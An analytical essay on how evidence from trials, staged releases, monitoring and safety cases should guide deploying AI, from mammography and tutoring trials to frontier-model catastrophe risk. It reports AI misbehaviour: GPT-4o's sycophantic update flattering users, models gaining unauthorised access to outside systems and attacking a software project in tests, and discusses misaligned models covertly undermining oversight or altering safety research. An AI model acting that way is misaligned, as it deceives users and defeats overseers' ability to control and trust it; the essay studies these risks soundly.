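The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long accepted treatments on this kind of evidence. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. Engineers can justify a bridge from theory because they know most of what affects it. Medical theories are much less complete, and trusting them has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed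 removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed this was false. Researchers stopped another trial early, in which people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, because those taking the supplements developed more cancer and died more often than the comparison group.

London concludes that doctors should not reject an accurate AI system just because nobody can explain its answers. If an explainable system misses more tumours than an opaque one, choosing it leads to more deaths, and London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". The argument is conditional on how hospitals use a system: they should use it only for the specific tasks on which researchers have tested it, compare it with standard care in trials, and recheck its accuracy as circumstances change.

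Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that accuracy alone doesn't help patients. Doctors also have to accept a system's output and interpret it correctly, and they may be more likely to do both if they understand the system. A system that doctors understand could therefore save more lives than a slightly more accurate one that they don't.

This reply is strongest against people who judge a system only by its accuracy on stored cases. A trial that measures patient outcomes already captures the effects of outputs that doctors ignored or misread. Researchers can also test the value of explanations by showing them to some doctors and not to others. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate.

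Explanations can also reveal a flaw before anyone gets hurt. In a case London discusses, a neural network learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma. London answers that the network accurately predicted deaths under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision nobody had tested it on. A trial of that decision would also have exposed the problem, but patients might have died in it.

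### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest trial of AI in cancer screening measured results in London's sense. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

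With AI support, radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a negative result. In an earlier analysis of the trial, AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one is due. Over two years there were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 12% fewer per woman. This difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI support as no worse than standard reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard. A health service can conclude that AI support saves radiologists' time without making screening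 much worse, but not yet that it prevents interval cancers.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group (338 against 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of this gap, but the rest implies that many of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some women with these cancers may have gained from early treatment, while others may have been treated for a tumour that would never have harmed them. Only longer follow-up can show how common each outcome was.

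The trial covered one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Results elsewhere have differed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares three prospective studies. Cancer detection rose by 29% in the Swedish trial, by about 14% in a Korean programme where one radiologist reads each image, and by only 4% in a third study where AI replaced one of two radiologists. The review includes a combined figure with a warning against using it, because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

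### Three trials of AI tutors

The results of AI tutors depend even more clearly on context. Researchers usually report the tutors' effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores vary. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. In half of the classes, teachers built lessons around Gemini for eight weeks. They set the learning objectives, had pupils work with Gemini in pairs, and then led a discussion. About 69% of pupils in these classes used Gemini for at least the 12 hours requested. Pupils who were already strong in mathematics gained most. With so few classes, the estimate of the average gain is imprecise, and the true value could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49.

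In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied struggling pupils at 18 Tennessee middle schools who practised mathematics on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The pupils gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as expected from earlier research on Khan Academy without AI. Although the tutor was one click away, pupils rarely asked it for help. In the second year, the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

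In a University of Maryland trial, reported in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add an AI tutor to their courses. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor reduced final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses, the estimated reduction was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not significant at the 5% level.

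The tutor itself probably did not do this much damage. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used it. If the whole effect came from them, their grades would have fallen by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. Some instructors may have taught differently because they had the tutor, or the instructors who got it may have differed from the others by chance. Also, only two instructors ended the term with the tutor set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving it to them.

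A school can't average these three results to predict what an AI tutor will do for its own pupils, because the trials differed in who led the lessons, how much students used the tutor, and what the control group had instead. In Tennessee, many pupils in the control group used other mathematics software, while qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports gains when instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, so the Maryland result doesn't show that AI tutors fail at universities in general.

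The Maryland trial was still useful to the university that ran it. The provost had asked for the study before offering the tutor to all 40,000 students (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university is holding off on a wider release. Waiting does little harm if few students want the tool, and the university can still release it more widely after a better trial.

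### Loosening review in stages

An organisation that has no trial to rely on can release a system gradually and reduce supervision as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. Physicians then review each decision afterwards until the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on.

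Suppose physicians find no mistakes in the first 100 cases. By the rule of three, Utah could be 95% confident that the system makes a mistake with fewer than about 3% of patients. After 500 cases without a mistake, the limit would be about 0.6%. These limits are fairly loose. A system that fails with one patient in 100 has a 37% chance of making no mistakes in the first 100 cases, but less than a 1% chance of making none in 500.

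Whether such limits are good enough depends on how much harm a mistake can do. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, so most mistakes should be minor. The same record would be poor evidence for letting an AI system prescribe blood thinners.

Physicians may also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Utah had already let an AI system from another company, Doctronic, renew existing prescriptions, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. After a second physician looked at the disputed cases, at least one physician had found 97% of the renewals appropriate. Physicians who disagree about 6% of cases can't reliably measure a failure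 rate of 0.6%. They would need clearer criteria, or they could count only mistakes serious enough that nearly all physicians would agree on them.

Checking only a weekly sample makes the last stage cheaper, but problems take longer to find. If physicians check 2% of prescriptions, on average the system makes 50 mistakes for each one they see. A company could reduce this number by checking unusual cases more often, or by asking every patient a few weeks later whether the treatment caused problems.

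The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the acne pilot to twelve months unless the parties extend it. This favours withdrawal, because the state has to make a new decision to continue the pilot but can let it end by doing nothing.

### When updates make the evidence out of date

All this evidence describes the tested version of each system. The Swedish trial enrolled women in 2021 and 2022 and used version 1.7.0 of the program Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). A hospital that installs a later version has to judge how far the results still apply. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks of the trial, so the measured gain reflects both models.

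An update can also undermine the reasoning behind a staged release. If Nolla Health replaced its model after 500 clean cases, those cases would provide little evidence about any new kind of mistake. After 50 clean cases with the new model, the 95% limit from those cases alone would be 6%, ten times as high as before the update. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar quoted by TechTarget on the Doctronic pilot, warns that once people have accepted a tool, its vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it first faced.

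Freezing every system would solve this problem, but known faults would then go unfixed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, offers a compromise. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan along with the original device. The plan contains the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing each one, and an assessment of the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

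For example, the manufacturer of a mammography program might plan to retrain it on images from a second brand of scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least as many of 1,000 known cancers as the old one, with no more false alarms. If the new version failed, the manufacturer would keep the old one. Setting the threshold in advance prevents the manufacturer from choosing a more convenient one after seeing the results.

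But passing a test on stored images is weaker evidence than passing a trial. Two versions with equal scores on those images can behave differently on new ones, and the test doesn't show how radiologists will respond to the new version's alerts. The manufacturer could reduce the risk from an update by first releasing it to a few randomly chosen clinics.

Change plans suit narrow-purpose devices, because engineers can list the likely changes and a test for each. Nobody can do this for a general-purpose chatbot, whose next version may differ in thousands of ways. A firm that builds a product on such a model can often keep using a fixed version for a while and test the new one on its own cases before switching.

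### Monitoring after release

The system's surroundings change even if nobody updates it, so the people responsible for it have to keep measuring its results. Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish trial, told ecancer that health services should introduce AI with continuous monitoring, because its influence may vary between screening programmes and over time.

One clinic may be too small to notice a serious decline. In the Swedish trial, screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. If a clinic screens 10,000 women a year and the AI's benefit disappears entirely, the number of cancers it detects would fall from about 64 to 50 a year. Chance alone makes that count vary by about 8 either way, so the clinic could easily mistake the fall for chance variation. In a national programme that screens 500,000 women a year, the monthly count would fall from about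 267 to 208, and chance variation is only about 16. Clinics that share their data can detect problems that each might miss alone.

Monitors also need a comparison group. If detection falls, the system may have got worse, or fewer women may have cancer that year. A programme can tell these apart by continuing to assign a small random share of women to standard reading. This also keeps some radiologists practised at reading without AI, which makes it easier to withdraw the system.

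### How OpenAI withdrew an update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic. It praised bad ideas, encouraged users' anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to reduce the problem. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

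OpenAI had first tested the update on a small scale. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and chose to go ahead. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The small-scale test also relied on users' satisfaction, and because people tend to enjoy flattery, it made a harmful change look like an improvement.

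Several circumstances made a quick reversal possible. OpenAI could still run the previous version. ChatGPT runs on servers that OpenAI controls, so the company could change the model for everyone without asking users to install anything. The fault was also common and easy to see, and users posted examples within hours. The new version was only three days old, so hardly anyone had come to rely on it.

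Many AI systems lack one or more of these advantages. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded. A hospital that has deleted its old software, or let its licence expire, can't go back to it. If a fault affects one conversation in a million, even a large number of users won't notice it. An organisation can prepare for some of these problems by keeping the old version ready, rehearsing the switch back to it, and deciding before release which results would trigger a withdrawal and who can order it.

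### Harm that withdrawal doesn't undo

Restoring the old model did not reverse what people had done on the new one's advice. If a user had stopped taking a prescribed drug because ChatGPT praised the decision, the damage might already have been permanent. Staged release limits the number of people exposed to a fault, but it doesn't make each injury less severe. If a system kills one patient in 200, a first stage of 100 patients has about a 39% chance of including at least one death. When even one failure would be unacceptable, developers need to have limits on the system's actions in place before the first stage begins.

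Some harms appear too slowly for a trial or monitoring to catch them in time. The Swedish researchers needed two years of follow-up to count interval cancers. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A trial that ended with the practice problems would have found a benefit. If a harm takes two years to appear and the developer releases a new model every six months, the evidence will concern a model that has already been replaced.

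People can also become dependent on a system, which makes withdrawing it harmful. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. The doctors may have lost skill by relying on AI, but the study was not randomised, so the fall may have had another cause. If they did lose skill, switching the system off would leave patients worse off than if the centres had never used it. Withdrawal can also harm users who are attached to a system. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

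The people exposed to an untested system may also never have agreed to it. In Sierra Leone, the researchers obtained consent from parents and teachers and assent from pupils, and a national ethics committee reviewed the trial. Users of the sycophantic GPT-4o received the update automatically. Utah's acne patients choose to use an AI prescriber, but they may take the state's permission as a sign that the system is safe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states in the agreement that it is not an endorsement, but this only helps patients who are told about it. Consent is hardest to obtain from bystanders. Pedestrians can't opt out when a company tests new driving software on a public street, so permission has to come from a public authority that can attach conditions and revoke it.

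## Decisions when a catastrophe cannot be given a probability

Releasing a system in stages limits the damage when its first failures injure only a few people. It gives much less protection if the first failure could be a catastrophe, such as an AI system helping someone start a pandemic or escaping its developer's control. People deciding whether to use the system then have no record of how often such a failure occurs.

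### The break-even probability

Suppose a system causes a catastrophe with probability p, resulting in a loss C, and otherwise brings a benefit B. The expected result of using the system is (1 − p)B − pC, which is positive only if p is below B/(B + C). If the loss is 10,000 times the benefit, this break-even probability is about 1 in 10,000. The expected result is then a gain of about 0.9B if p = 10^-5, and a loss of about 9B if p = 10^-3.

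For ordinary failures, about 3,000 representative tests would usually be enough to tell a rate of 10^-3 from one of 10^-5, but nobody can run 3,000 trials of a catastrophe. If the danger is a flaw that each new model either has or lacks, every release is a single trial. Twenty releases in a row would pass without a catastrophe 98% of the time if the probability were 10^-3 per release, and 99.98% of the time if it were 10^-5, so such a record barely helps in choosing between the two figures.

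Developers can test for dangerous behaviour in simulations, but the results alone don't give a probability of catastrophe. Developers also have to guess whether the model, which may have detected the test, would behave the same way in deployment, whether anyone would stop it, and how much damage it would do.

*AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) uses the term "severe uncertainty" for cases where people can't meaningfully quantify what they don't know. It divides risk into the source of harm, the people and things exposed to it, and how vulnerable these are. Engineers can estimate all three for an earthquake in a mapped city. Developers of a general-purpose AI model don't know all the uses people will find for it, so they can't say who will be exposed or how vulnerable those people are. The paper's example is a model that can write code. Anyone can foresee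 that somebody will try to make it write malware, but it is unclear how to give this a probability before the model is in wide use.

People who give probabilities disagree widely. When 22 forecasters and specialists with opposing views compared their reasons, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. These figures cover all AI over many decades, so neither is an estimate of the risk from releasing one model.

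### Rules for deciding

One option is to put a best guess into the break-even formula anyway. If experts disagree, the decision-maker can use a weighted average of their estimates that favours the experts they trust more. If one expert estimates 1 in 100,000 and another 1 in 1,000, the average exceeds the break-even probability of 1 in 10,000 once the more pessimistic expert gets more than about 9% of the weight. A developer who gives that expert 5% will therefore go ahead, even if a critic who gives the same expert 15% objects. This method uses whatever knowledge people have, but the result depends almost entirely on how they weight the experts, which no evidence can settle.

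Worst-case reasoning, which decision theorists call maximin, favors the option whose worst possible result is least bad, so it doesn't require probabilities. This seems sensible when the other choice means risking everyone's life for a modest gain. The main objection is that refusing AI could also end in disaster. If an AI system might have designed a vaccine against a pandemic that kills billions, the worst result of refusing the system is about as bad as the worst result of using it.

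The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), limits worst-case reasoning to cases where people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and face a realistic threat of an unacceptable outcome. The last condition excludes far-fetched disasters. But people who disagree about AI often disagree about which disasters are realistic, and that is partly a disagreement about probability.

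A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk that people set in advance, such as HSE's limit of one in 5,000 per year for accidents that kill 50 or more people. Setting it early makes it harder to excuse a risk once a company has money at stake. It is difficult to show whether an AI system is above or below such a limit. Developers usually use a capability threshold instead, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. They can test for this ability, but the probability of an attack also depends on how many people would attempt one and how well the safeguards work.

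Developers can also compare a model's risk with the existing risk. If several companies already offer equally capable models, withholding one more may prevent little harm. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic considers both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk they add to the danger from other developers' models.

The objection to relying on marginal risk is that many small additions can make a large total. Suppose ten companies each create an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year. The last to enter the market raises the total from about 0.9% to 1.0% and can truthfully say that most of the danger was already there. But each of the ten can say that the other nine create most of the danger, and together they have created a yearly risk of about 1%.

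### Safety cases

A developer that cannot measure the probability of a catastrophe can still argue that it is low. *Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, made completely and clearly enough to withstand criticism. Industries such as railways and nuclear power adopted safety cases after major accidents, because rules that prescribed technical details had encouraged companies to check off requirements instead of understanding their risks.

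A safety case begins with a main claim, divides it into narrower claims, and supports each with evidence. For an AI model, the main claim might be that it will not cause a catastrophe in its first year of use. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe several kinds of argument for such a claim. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it would not try because it has good aims.

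Kaas and Habli separate the facts in a safety case from the value judgement about how much safety is enough. An engineer can measure whether a lift's cables are 100 times as strong as the heaviest load requires, but somebody has to decide whether they should be 1,000 times as strong before anyone can call the lift safe enough.

Even a well-supported safety case can reach a false conclusion. Kaas and Habli call its conclusions "fallible knowledge" because new evidence can overturn them, unlike the conclusion of a valid proof from true premises. Their example is an AI system that predicts when intensive care patients can breathe without a ventilator. A hospital may have good reason to believe the system is safe and still be wrong. Kaas and Habli argue that this fallibility is unavoidable for AI systems.

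Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when the stakes are very high, the chance of a mistake in an argument can matter more than the risk calculated in it. Suppose a safety case puts the probability of catastrophe at 10^-5, but there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw. If the probability of catastrophe is 1% when the argument is flawed, the total is 0.99 × 10^-5 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1.1 × 10^-4. That is eleven times the calculated figure and just above the break-even probability in the earlier example. Further calculation within the same argument would barely reduce the total, but an independent review, or a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions, could reduce it much more.

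### How developers and the EU define acceptable risk

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires signatories to consider four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI.

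The table compares the code with OpenAI's safety framework from April 2025, Google DeepMind's from September 2025, and the third version of Anthropic's, from 2026.

| Framework | How it classifies danger | Basis for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Risk tiers that each developer defines, mainly by capabilities | The developer determines that the risks are acceptable, allowing a safety margin |
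| OpenAI | "High" and "critical" capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and AI research | The company's reviewers accept a safety case |
| Anthropic | Thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons, with a separate assessment of misalignment | Regular reports assess the risk and argue that it is acceptable |

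OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition sets no limit on how probable such harm may be. The other frameworks also define acceptable risk mainly through capabilities and qualitative judgements instead of a maximum probability. This avoids false precision, but it leaves a company to decide what counts as safe enough and whether its model meets that standard. The EU code adds some outside scrutiny, because signatories must explain their criteria and decisions to the EU's AI Office.

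The frameworks also differ in how firmly they bind a company. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it first meets conditions such as announcing the change publicly. The third version of Anthropic's framework dropped the company's commitments to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was under control. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

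### Anthropic's case for low risk

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a detailed attempt at a safety argument of this kind. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. One part concerns the risk that a misaligned model in a high-stakes setting could use its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them or with the organisation's decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. For example, it could alter the results of safety research.

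Anthropic judged this risk to be "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

Anthropic divides misalignment into three categories. For each, the expected harm depends on how likely the misalignment is to exist, how much damage it would do if nobody intervened, and how likely safeguards are to fail:

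| Category | Anthropic's argument |
|---|---|
| Known misalignment | It exists, but the expected harm is low and safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown misalignment across most situations | It is very unlikely to exist, but safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it does |
| Unknown misalignment in particular situations | The expected harm is low, and safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe |

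Much of this relies on another claim, that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If that is true, finding no sign of severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and their checks would detect 90% of such models. If they find nothing, the probability falls to about 1%. If the checks would detect only half of such models, it falls to about 5%. If a misaligned model could always evade the checks, the probability would stay at 10% however many they ran.

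An error in an assumption shared by several parts of an argument would affect all of them at once. If a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a probability of 1 in 10, its probability is 1 in 1,000. If there is a 5% chance that a shared assumption is wrong, and each failure would then have a probability of 1 in 2, the overall probability rises to about 7 in 1,000.

Searches can also miss evidence that nobody has hidden. After its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. While assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic later found that this search had left out some transcripts of runs with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January. When it published the risk report, Anthropic had also not yet reviewed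 the transcripts of the July test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project.

### METR's review

METR reviewed the misalignment argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

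It is consistent to accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it. A bridge inspector may find an engineer's calculations inadequate and still expect the bridge to hold because only bicycles use it. That reason would no longer apply once lorries started to cross. Similarly, the argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited becomes weaker as models improve, and by then a developer needs to have better safeguards or better evidence of alignment.

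Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

METR had reached a similar verdict in an earlier review of Anthropic's February report on the risk from AI that automates research (METR, 2026). It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because its own evaluations, and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field of research, indicated that the model was not capable enough.

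By the summer of 2026, the argument from limited capabilities had become weaker for automated AI research. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic treats AI progress at twice its pace before AI assistance as a sign that automated research may be becoming dangerous. Anthropic judged that its models had not reached this point, but with less confidence than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

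Outsiders can't fully check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Publishing the evidence could therefore increase the risk it helps people assess. But much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation.

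Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders should be able to read the evidence and reach their own conclusions. Cotra, who works at METR, considers AI companies' current safety claims too imprecise to verify or disprove. On this view, evaluators should investigate open questions about risk and publish what they find, instead of only checking a company's argument. This would also let outsiders judge whether the evaluators are competent and independent.

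### Proceeding with safeguards

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". The company hopes to raise the industry's standards by building advanced AI responsibly. Amodei argues that it has far more influence if its models are among the best, and points to costly decisions such as adopting strict biological safeguards, delaying the release of Mythos and supporting a Californian AI safety law when regulation was unpopular.

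Suppose AI development will continue whatever one company does, and a careful leading company would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a careless one would have a 3% chance. If the careful company stopped, a careless one could take the lead and triple the risk. The careful company could therefore be right to continue, even though a 1% risk is far above any reasonable limit. This argument holds only if the company stays careful under commercial pressure and its presence does not speed up the race. If competition between the two raised the risk to 4%, the careful company would have made things worse by taking part.

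### Putting the burden of proof on developers

Critics reply that the people creating the danger should have to show that it is acceptable. On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

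There are good reasons to place the burden of proof on developers. They have most of the evidence and receive much of the profit, while nearly everyone exposed to a global catastrophe has no say in the decision. If critics had to prove the danger first, a company could avoid restrictions by not looking for evidence of it. British safety law already places a similar burden on operators, who must justify leaving out a precaution under the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle.

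However, the outcome depends on how much proof critics demand. No developer can currently show that the risk from a very capable model is below 1 in 10,000, so requiring this would amount to a ban. Some critics would accept a ban, while others could ask for something achievable, such as independent access to the evidence and a commitment to stop if specified warning signs appear. A ban on one company or in one country would also leave the danger from other developers in place, which is why Cotra favours technical standards shared across the industry and internationally.

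### The cost of delay

Waiting would also lead to deaths if advanced AI would save lives. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, a six-week delay in reaching that point would result in about 700,000 more deaths. On a simple count of lives, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by more than about 1 in 11,500.

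In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone now alive will die without a major medical advance, so even a high risk of catastrophe could be worth taking if success would give people much longer lives. Bostrom still finds that a short pause before full deployment is often best, because safety may improve quickly once developers have the finished system to study.

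This argument considers only people who already exist. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from living, while delaying AI would mostly postpone its benefits to them. People who give future generations much weight will therefore accept long delays for small reductions in risk. Even for people alive today, the case for developing AI quickly depends on how much it would extend their lives, which is as uncertain as the probability of catastrophe.

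### Anthropic's training delay

After the incidents of mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, according to Cotra. Amodei went further on 30 November, announcing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

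The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. A delay at one company may slow the whole field by less, because competitors can carry on, and Anthropic itself is continuing its smaller-scale research.

On this estimate, the delay would gain less time but also lead to fewer deaths. If life-saving advances also arrive only two and a half days later, about 41,000 lives would be lost under the earlier assumptions, instead of 700,000. The delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of extinction by more than about 1 in 200,000.

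The delay could achieve this even if it barely postponed dangerous capabilities, because it also gives Anthropic six weeks to improve the security and alignment of its next model. The forecast of 2 to 3 days does not measure that benefit. Anthropic can check whether particular safeguards have improved, but neither it nor its critics can measure a 1-in-200,000 change in the probability of a catastrophe.

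## Responsibility for outcomes nobody foresaw

Trials, safety cases and delays make unforeseen harm less likely, but some will still happen. When it does, the usual tests of responsibility may not identify anyone who should answer for it.

In a hypothetical case, an airport buys an interceptor that detects intruding drones and, without human approval, brings them down with a net. It keeps learning from the drones it catches, and after several months it has come to rely on their flashing lights to identify them. One evening it fires at a jogger wearing a flashing armband, who falls and breaks a wrist. The manufacturer had tested the interceptor thoroughly, and the airport's head of security had studied the results before switching it on, but nobody had considered that it might mistake a flashing armband for a drone.

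### The responsibility gap

The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, writing about autonomous weapons in 2022, list four conditions for holding a person morally responsible for an outcome: the person intended it, their action caused it, they understood its effects and moral significance, and they had some freedom to choose differently.

Unpredictability prevents the conditions of intention and understanding from being met. The head of security intended to protect the runway, and someone who intends to switch on a machine does not intend everything it causes. The head of security also could not weigh an outcome that nobody had imagined. Taddeo and Blanchard think causation is a problem too, because intended actions can have unintended effects. That looks like the problem of intention again, since the jogger would have been unharmed if nobody had switched the interceptor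 on. But causation is still difficult to establish, because many people contribute to an AI system and investigators may be unable to work out whose contribution mattered. The condition of choice is mostly unaffected, unless a superior ordered the person to use the system.

Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. Three years later, the philosopher Robert Sparrow used it to argue against autonomous weapons. Sparrow imagines a weapon that bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled surrender. Its designers built it to act in ways they had not scripted, its commander did not control its choice, and punishing a machine is meaningless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that armies must not use weapons likely to kill in this way, since the laws of war require someone to be responsible.

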